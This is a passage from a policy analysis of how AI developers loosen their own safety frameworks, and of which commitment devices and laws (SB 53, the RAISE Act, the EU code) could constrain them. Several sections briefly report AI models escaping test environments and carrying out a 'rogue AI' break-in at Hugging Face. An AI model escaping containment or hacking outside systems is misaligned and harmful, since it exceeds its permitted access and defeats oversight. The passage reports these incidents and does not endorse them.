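- If it does, waiting costs the developer 100.
- Loosening the promise instead costs it 40 in lost trust.
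- Releasing Heron without the safeguards does 300 of harm to other people.

| Situation | What the developer does if Heron crosses | Developer's expected gain | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no promise | Releases Heron | 0 | 60 |
| It makes a promise that nobody believes | Loosens it | 0 | 60 |
| It makes a promise that people wrongly believe | Loosens it | 30 − 0.2 × 40 = 22 | 60 |
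| It makes a promise that is too costly to loosen | Waits | 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 | 0 |

A promise that the developer will keep is worth 10 to it in advance, which is better than no promise. But if Heron crosses the threshold, the developer loses 40 by loosening the rule and 100 by waiting, so it loosens the rule. It knew all these figures when it made the promise, so it has learned nothing since. This makes the change a case of time inconsistency rather than an honest correction, in which the developer finds out that the rule was bad.

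If the public expects the developer to abandon a promise it can easily escape, nobody believes that promise and the developer's payoff is 0, compared with 10 for a promise it can't easily escape. If the public doesn't expect this, the escapable promise has the highest payoff, at 22. A developer's willingness to bind itself is therefore some evidence of whether it means to keep its word.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) argues that a negotiator who can't back down may get a better deal than one who is free to compromise, but only if the other side can see the constraint and the negotiator can't quietly undo it. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from a well-known case of self-binding, in which Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the crew had wax in their ears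 and orders to ignore him. Most safety frameworks have no equivalent of this crew, because the people who would have to refuse a change report to the people who want it.

Elster was more sceptical in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he stressed that people who write constitutions often want to bind others rather than themselves. That may apply to AI companies too. Executives who entrench a safety rule also bind their successors, who may know more than they did.

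In the example, a device is strong enough if it raises the cost of loosening the promise, or lowers the cost of keeping it, by more than 60.

### Waiting periods

A developer could promise to observe a waiting period between publishing a looser rule and applying it, while applying tighter rules at once. This makes it harder to change a rule for the sake of a particular model. Suppose Heron's safeguards need 100 more days and each day of delay costs the developer 1 million dollars. Keeping the rule would then cost 100 million dollars. Loosening it would cost 40 million in lost trust, plus 1 million for each day of the waiting period, so keeping the rule is cheaper if that period is longer than 60 days.

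The United States applies this idea to congressional pay. Under the 27th Amendment, a change in pay can't take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives. None of the four documents in the table has a similar rule. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each required a 60-day delay, the old text would still have applied to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview, which all came out within 42 days of a revision. A 30-day delay would not have covered Mythos Preview.

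A developer could get around a waiting period by loosening its rules well before it needs to, although that would at least give critics time to respond. It could also call a loosening a clarification. Anthropic described most of version 3.1 as clarification, and Zhu counted four weakenings in it. It would help to treat any change that includes a weakening as a loosening, as Zhu's codebook does, but somebody would have to apply that test.

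A developer could also weaken its framework by reinterpreting it without changing the text. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and is also one of the two people who propose amendments. A waiting period for amendments has to apply to its own repeal, since otherwise the developer could remove it immediately and avoid the delay.

The main drawback is that a developer might have to keep following a rule for two months after it turned out to be dangerous, such as a required test that leaks hazardous information. An exception for emergencies would solve this if someone other than the developer's management had to agree that there was an emergency.

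### A veto for an independent body

A veto takes the decision away from the people who would gain from a looser rule. The closest working example is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can require safeguards and stop the company from releasing a model. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Its requests for more information had held up other models. Kolter said the company hadn't pushed back.

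This is evidence that such a body can slow a company down, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed when or why the committee acted. It's unclear whether the committee could also veto a change to the Preparedness Framework. Its approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security", which might include rewriting the main safety document, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets the phrase. In the compliance document, OpenAI promises only to present material updates to the committee.

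Not For Private Gain also shows how a veto can fail without anyone abolishing it. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second director to the nonprofit's board alone within a year of the restructuring, but after ten months it hadn't. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments that led up to the Hugging Face breach.

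A committee that depends on management for information can veto only what management shows it. This is less of a problem for amendments than for model releases, because the committee can compare the old and new texts itself. A veto over amendments might therefore work with less staff and access than a veto over releases, provided that some members have no stake in the company's profits.

### A rule against lowering protection

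A developer could also promise that no revision will leave people less protected than before. Lawyers call this non-regression, and it is common in environmental and trade agreements. In their 2020 trade agreement, Britain and the European Union each promised not to weaken their labour standards below the existing level "in a manner affecting trade or investment". Such rules tend to be limited in this way, and a country can still weaken a standard if the effect on trade is too small to prove.

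Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the safeguards described in its Risk Reports more generally, it says only that it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Both passages constrain what Anthropic does while they are in force, but neither prevents the board from amending them.

The idea is hard to extend to a whole framework because it is hard to decide what counts as lower. If the rule protected each commitment separately, all seven developers that have revised their frameworks would have broken it. The rule would also have locked in mistakes. For example, Anthropic couldn't have moved from testing every three months to every six, even if the longer interval produced better tests.

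If a non-regression rule protected the overall level of safety, a developer could trade one commitment for another. Meta could argue that its many additions more than made up for dropping its old ban on releasing high-risk models. A rule that covers only a few named commitments, such as the duty to halt at a threshold, avoids most of this argument, but the developer then chooses which commitments to name.

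### Reviewers who are free to publish

Outside reviewers can't stop a revision, but by telling people what it does, they can increase the trust the developer loses. In the example, a clear public explanation might raise that loss from 40 to 70, but the developer would still loosen its promise because it would lose 100 by waiting. Publicity is therefore more likely to protect commitments that a developer loses little by keeping than those that would delay a major model.

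A reviewer who explains how easily the developer could escape a promise also makes people less likely to trust it wrongly. That misplaced trust was the most profitable outcome for the developer, so when it becomes less likely, the developer has more reason to accept a real constraint.

Anthropic's terms for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports would also suit reviewers of framework amendments. The reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic doesn't otherwise restrict what they publish, including any concerns about its conduct. It avoids choosing organisations whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. However, reviewing amendments is not the job of these reviewers, or of the outsiders now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

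Developers could extend external review from reports to amendments with little extra work. A developer could give a reviewer each proposed amendment two weeks early and let the reviewer publish a list of what the amendment weakens on the day it takes effect. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may still soften the criticism. Anthropic reduces that risk by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the final say on who reviews its reports, but it also calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work.

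### Contracts and law

A promise is harder to withdraw if someone else can enforce it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. According to Fortune (2025), the core promise is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. OpenAI made that promise to two public officials, so it can't drop the promise just by publishing a revised document.

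These agreements mostly govern who makes decisions and what they may consider. They don't contain the thresholds, tests or safeguards in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can still rewrite. A director who sincerely believed a looser threshold served the company's mission could vote for it without breaching the agreements. To protect the thresholds, the officials would have had to attach the framework to the agreements, or at least require OpenAI to get their consent before loosening it.

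Private contracts could do something similar. Heron's developer might promise a large hospital group to keep testing Heron every three months during their five-year contract. But the two parties can also agree to change the terms. A hospital that wants the newest model may waive the tests, although the people most at risk from a misused model are neither party's customers. Public officials are better placed to represent those people, if they have the staff and the will. Some laws now attach penalties to a developer's published framework.

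### Commitments that depend on rivals

A commitment that applies only if rivals adopt it too makes a promise cheaper to keep, whereas the devices so far make it harder to loosen. Suppose $70 million of the $100 million that waiting costs Heron's developer comes from customers who would leave for Osprey. If Osprey's developer has to wait as well, waiting costs only $30 million. Loosening the promise costs $40 million, so Heron's developer keeps it without any other device.

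Anthropic's appendix on competitors partly follows this logic. Google writes that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. For models that could automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends a very high level of security but adds that the field as a whole must adopt it.

OpenAI has supported some form of coordination among AI developers for years. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. It also called for public standards on when to stop a training run. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* called for the leading companies to agree on shared safety principles.

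The calls became more frequent after the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading companies "largely set their own rules". He wanted shared standards on when development should slow or stop, voluntary at first and eventually mandatory. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting that month. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents.

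The most specific proposal came on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the proposal's two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The position of the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

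OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of roughly 10. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

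Perplexity is a number, which a developer can't redefine as easily as a word like "substantial". But developers would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. A developer could also stay under a limit by making its model look worse than it is, for example by submitting an early version. Later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a model might become more dangerous while its score stayed the same.

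Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair in that OpenAI hasn't bound itself to anything so far, but the post is more useful as a proposal because it addresses the part of the problem that a single company can't solve. OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and a shared rule would reduce that disadvantage.

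Shared commitments can easily fail to take effect. Suppose five leading developers each promise to respect a limit if the other four do. If each of the others has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%. Requiring only three of the four raises the chance to 82%, but may leave one rival free to ignore the limit. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since regulators tend to distrust agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

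If a shared limit came into force, no company could loosen it alone, but the companies could still agree to loosen it together, and each might lose less trust that way. OpenAI wants the limits to evolve, so it matters who decides when they should. A body made up only of developers would have the same interest in looser limits that each developer has now.

### The objection that harder rules would be weaker ones

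A developer that knows it can't easily loosen a commitment may promise less in the first place and be slower to tighten its rules. Suppose Heron's developer is thinking of promising monthly searches for jailbreaks. There is a 50% chance that the searches will be useful, with a net benefit of 10 a year, and a 50% chance that they will be a waste, with a net loss of 12 a year. If the developer has to keep the promise for five years, it can expect to lose 5 (half of 50, minus half of 60). If it can drop the promise after one year when the searches prove useless, it can expect to gain 19 (half of 50, minus half of 12), so it will make the promise only if it has that option.

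The most direct evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its California compliance document. OpenAI can face penalties in California for failing to follow the compliance document, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The compliance document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and it does not promise to halt development at a critical level. It says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the Preparedness Framework makes a firmer but still conditional promise to work with outside evaluators.

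In other respects the Frontier Governance Framework goes further than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, a far lower threshold. It also addresses harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and sets no risk levels. So the enforceable document covers more kinds of harm but requires less when a model is dangerous. This is consistent with the objection, but also with the simpler explanation that OpenAI wrote one document to meet the legal minimum and left its other plans in the Preparedness Framework.

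In other texts too, developers seem to set their most ambitious standards where they are least bound to follow them. Anthropic's most demanding standards, including controls that even its chief executive couldn't get around, are recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't promise to follow alone. OpenAI introduced its strict new monitoring in a blog post. But a company might also word its hardest goals loosely simply because it doesn't yet know how to meet them.

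Some evidence goes against this objection. Developers kept adding commitments after California's law took effect, so legal enforcement hasn't stopped them from making new ones, although the law required some of these additions. Waiting periods and similar measures would test the objection best, but none of the four documents includes them, so nobody has yet seen how a developer writes a framework under such a measure.

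A developer could avoid much of the problem by protecting only some of its commitments. The best ones to protect are those it will predictably want to escape, such as a promise to halt at a threshold or to let outsiders check its results. It could leave the details of its tests easy to change. It could also give new commitments a trial year, during which it could withdraw them with an explanation. A waiting period or a veto would apply only after that year. Under that rule, Heron's developer would still have good reason to try the monthly searches.

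## What transparency laws require when a framework changes

The waiting periods, vetoes and other measures described above are voluntary, but laws now regulate parts of the revision process. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

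The table compares the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted.

| Question | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a developer weaken its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the framework stays "state-of-the-art" |
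| Must it disclose the change? | New text and a justification, within 30 days | As in California | Changelog and full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but perhaps only a summary to the public |
| Can it be penalised for breaking the version in force? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | Not under the code itself, but the European Commission can enforce the AI Act |

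### Freedom to weaken

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it could change "will" to "may" throughout its framework and still cover all ten. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, which rules out some vagueness but still allows lax rules.

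The European code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the main risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and to allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This amounts to a commitment to pause if it doesn't, and a signatory can't remove that commitment by rewriting its own framework. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can weaken the commitment by loosening those criteria.

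The requirement to stay "state-of-the-art" limits how far a company can weaken its framework. A company that dropped a test its main rivals all use would have trouble meeting that standard. The standard may offer less protection if the whole industry drops the test, and the AI Office would have to decide whether an abandoned practice still counts as state-of-the-art.

### What a developer has to disclose

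In California, the duty to publish applies when a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, but the law doesn't define that term (DLA Piper, 2025). The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions by January 2027, none of which concerns this term. For now, each developer is the first to judge whether its own revisions are material. A developer that changed only a footnote might well decide that it didn't have to explain the change, although Anthropic's version 2.2 shows that a change to a footnote can be important.

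A justification explains why a framework changed but needn't identify what changed. Microsoft's line about its review interval gave a reason for the change but not its direction, and a line like that might be enough for SB 53. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to keep old versions online, and it lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they describe and justify the redaction.

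SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that described a looser threshold as a stricter one could be in breach, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. The rule would be harder to use against a company that didn't mention the threshold.

The European code requires developers to record more detail but publish less. They must give every update a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. The AI Office receives the unredacted text, so it can compare the old and new versions. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the changelog.

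Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and record any breaches since the last assessment. They must do this sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example because of a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including another company's.

### Penalties

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis. A July 2025 draft would also have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't include that requirement. Without audits, the state has to learn of breaches from staff, incidents or what developers publish.

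A million-dollar penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. In the earlier example, Heron's developer lost $100 million by waiting for safeguards. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat one decision as several violations, but it would have to find a great many before the penalties exceeded the cost of the delay.

The penalty doesn't apply to amendments, so SB 53 may encourage developers to loosen a commitment they expect to break. They would then only have to publish the new text and a justification.

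Following the European code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act, and breaking it isn't an offence in itself. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). These powers began on 2 August 2026 and were only four months old in early December, so it is hard to predict how strictly the Commission will use them when a framework changes.

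### A raised threshold, date by date

Suppose Heron's developer is subject to SB 53 and has signed the European code. Its framework requires safeguards if Heron doubles people's scores on the weapons test. In February 2027, Heron triples their scores. The developer raises the threshold from double to quadruple and releases Heron without the safeguards.

| Date | What the developer does | California | EU code |
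|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 26 February | Finds that Heron triples scores | Releasing Heron now without safeguards would risk a penalty | Releasing it would break the code |
| Monday 1 March | Approves the higher threshold, with immediate effect | No notice or consent required | No consent required, but the update needs a changelog |
| Monday 8 March | | Nothing due | The AI Office must have the full text by now |
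| Wednesday 10 March | Releases Heron | Must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results | Must give the AI Office a detailed case that the risks are acceptable |
| Wednesday 31 March | | Must have published the new framework and a justification | Must publish a summary only if necessary |

For three weeks, Californians could use Heron while the developer's website still showed the old threshold. A careful reader might notice the tripled score in the summary published on 10 March and conclude that the developer had broken its framework, and the developer could wait until 31 March to publish its explanation.

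SB 53 doesn't make clear which threshold applies before the developer publishes its revised framework. The Act requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and the published one may still require safeguards at a doubling. The 30-day allowance suggests that a new text can take effect before anyone outside the company sees it, but the attorney general could argue that the developer had to follow the old threshold until it published the new one.

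In Europe, the developer would have to explain why the risk from a model that triples novices' scores is acceptable, even with a margin for error. The AI Office would have received the old and new thresholds at least two days before the release and could start asking questions.

The code also requires signatories to confirm their framework at least two weeks before they release a model. This requirement appears in the part about creating a framework, so it may not cover updates. If it does, the developer couldn't release Heron in Europe until 15 March, and the code would already impose a short waiting period, which the developers' own amendment rules lack.

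### Which document the law covers

All this assumes that the developer made its promise in the document the law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a compliance document alongside their voluntary framework, so either company can make a promise in the voluntary framework and leave it out of the compliance document.

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The same document serves as the public summary of its framework under the European code, and Europe's AI Office is entitled to the full text. OpenAI therefore has up to three documents to revise, and the public can read only two of them.

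The difference could matter for a model like Astra, which reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. The highest cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework closely resembles that level, but the document doesn't include the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development there. It only prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high. If OpenAI ignored the promise to halt, it would break its voluntary framework but probably not the one it wrote for SB 53. The European code would still require OpenAI to stop development if the company judged the risks unacceptable.

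OpenAI could also delete the halt from the Preparedness Framework without owing California a justification, if the state accepts OpenAI's division between the documents. A court might reject that division, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and its compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The ban on misleading statements applies to statements about either document, so the state could act if OpenAI told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't.

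Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Zhu, the compliance framework's section on amendments follows SB 53 almost word for word and adds a promise to publish a changelog. A promise can gain legal force when Anthropic moves it from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework, as may have happened with the security reviews it removed from the policy in February 2026.

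So far, changes to Anthropic's thresholds have mostly started in its voluntary policy. In July 2026, Anthropic made the automated-research threshold in that policy harder to cross. It revised its compliance document 16 days later, so the enforceable threshold very probably became harder to cross too. SB 53 allowed this and only required Anthropic to publish the revised document and justify the change.

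Companies have good reasons to keep two documents besides the differing definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework, unlike the compliance document, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. A company may also be more willing to set itself an ambitious rule if it can't be sued for breaking it. But keeping two documents may leave outsiders unable to enforce the promises they most want to hold companies to.

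### Pressure to change the laws

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August 2026 the company became the first major developer to call for changes to the law. In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

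The request followed the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not require anyone to report. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this gap a mistake.

The changes Constantin lists don't affect the rules on revising frameworks. OpenAI could also bind itself to better monitoring under the existing law, SB 53, by writing the monitoring it introduced in August into its compliance document. An amended law would achieve more, because OpenAI could later remove its commitment, and the commitment wouldn't bind its rivals.

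A federal law could instead override the state rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, however, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still described an "absence of federal legislation" at the end of March. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examined the choices California faces in implementing SB 53, which suggests that no federal law had displaced it by then.

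### Early evidence

If the duty to justify revisions made developers more open, they should have announced more of their changes after the duty took effect. Zhu compared three revisions from before 2026 with five from after SB 53 took effect, leaving out xAI's, which came with no description of the changes.

| Measure | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not clearly announced | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
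| Changes not mentioned at all | 23% | 35% |

There are far too few revisions to show an effect of the law in either direction, and too few to draw conclusions from the small fall in weakenings, from 78% to 72% of changes to existing commitments. Only Anthropic and Google appear in both columns of the table. Anthropic announced its changes less clearly in the later period, while Google announced its changes more clearly. Anthropic's voluntary policy is also a poor test of SB 53 because it isn't the company's compliance document. Without Anthropic, the share of changes not clearly announced was almost the same in both periods, at 65% before 2026 and 67% afterwards.

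A high rate doesn't mean anyone broke the law either, since neither California's law nor the European code requires a developer to identify every change. The comparison leaves out the revision that raises the most direct question about compliance, which xAI made without explanation on 30 June 2026. Zhu traced 44 material changes in it. xAI had renamed the document a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework just before SB 53 took effect. If SB 53 covers xAI and those changes add up to a material modification, the company had to publish a justification by 30 July. It may have published one that Zhu didn't find.

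### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it weakens or tightens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Heron's developer might justify its change by saying it had "updated our threshold to reflect the latest science". Under Zhu's rule, it would also have to write something like "Threshold for chemical and biological weapons raised from a doubling of scores to a quadrupling: weakened."

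Zhu would let developers meet the duty by publishing a redline. That seems too lenient, because Anthropic could have published a redline of version 3.0 and still left readers to work out whether each of the 86 changes weakened or tightened the framework.

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring a list of changes. Each of the eight revisions with an account contained 21 to 86 material changes. If a lawyer needed an hour for each entry, the longest list would take about two working weeks. SB 53 applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the people who rewrote the framework should already know most of what they changed. Companies may worry more about having to call their own change a weakening, since critics and lawyers could quote the admission.

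The duty would also need a workable definition of "weaker" and "stronger". Zhu's study is somewhat encouraging, because the two Claude models that coded a sample of the commitments agreed closely with Zhu about whether each had become weaker or stronger (an alpha of 0.92). But 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them in some ways and strengthened them in others. Developers would naturally describe those changes by what they strengthened, so a list would need a separate label for mixed changes.

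A developer could also comply in form only, by listing one lost safeguard among eighty trivial entries or describing each change so blandly that the list is useless. Zhu acknowledges the risk that redlines will mark every edit without flagging the important ones. Requiring developers to state the direction of each change helps, because readers can go straight to the entries marked "weakened" and can easily prove a label false. Someone still has to check for missing entries. In Europe, the AI Office could do this for every signatory, since it already receives both versions of each framework.

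The most serious objection to requiring a list of weakened commitments is that developers might write vaguer frameworks. A company that promised monthly tests would have to report a weakening if it began testing every two months, but it wouldn't if it had promised only "regular" tests. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to be vague, because it penalises them for breaking precise promises. A list would add some embarrassment to that incentive, and only when they loosened something. Anthropic publishes redlines and still has one of the most detailed frameworks, though it didn't publish a redline for its largest revision.

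This objection is harder to answer when a company has both a document designated for SB 53 and a separate voluntary safety policy. If the duty covered only the SB 53 document, it wouldn't apply to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where most of the disputed changes were made. If it covered every published safety policy, some companies might stop publishing voluntary ones. A reasonable compromise would be to cover any document that a developer publicly cites as evidence of how it manages catastrophic risk, so that a company could avoid the duty only by not citing the document this way.

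California would probably need to amend SB 53 to require itemised lists of changes, but New York may not need a new law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the RAISE Act gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including a rule that developers send it their frameworks. It could therefore ask for a list of changes with each new version, starting in 2027.
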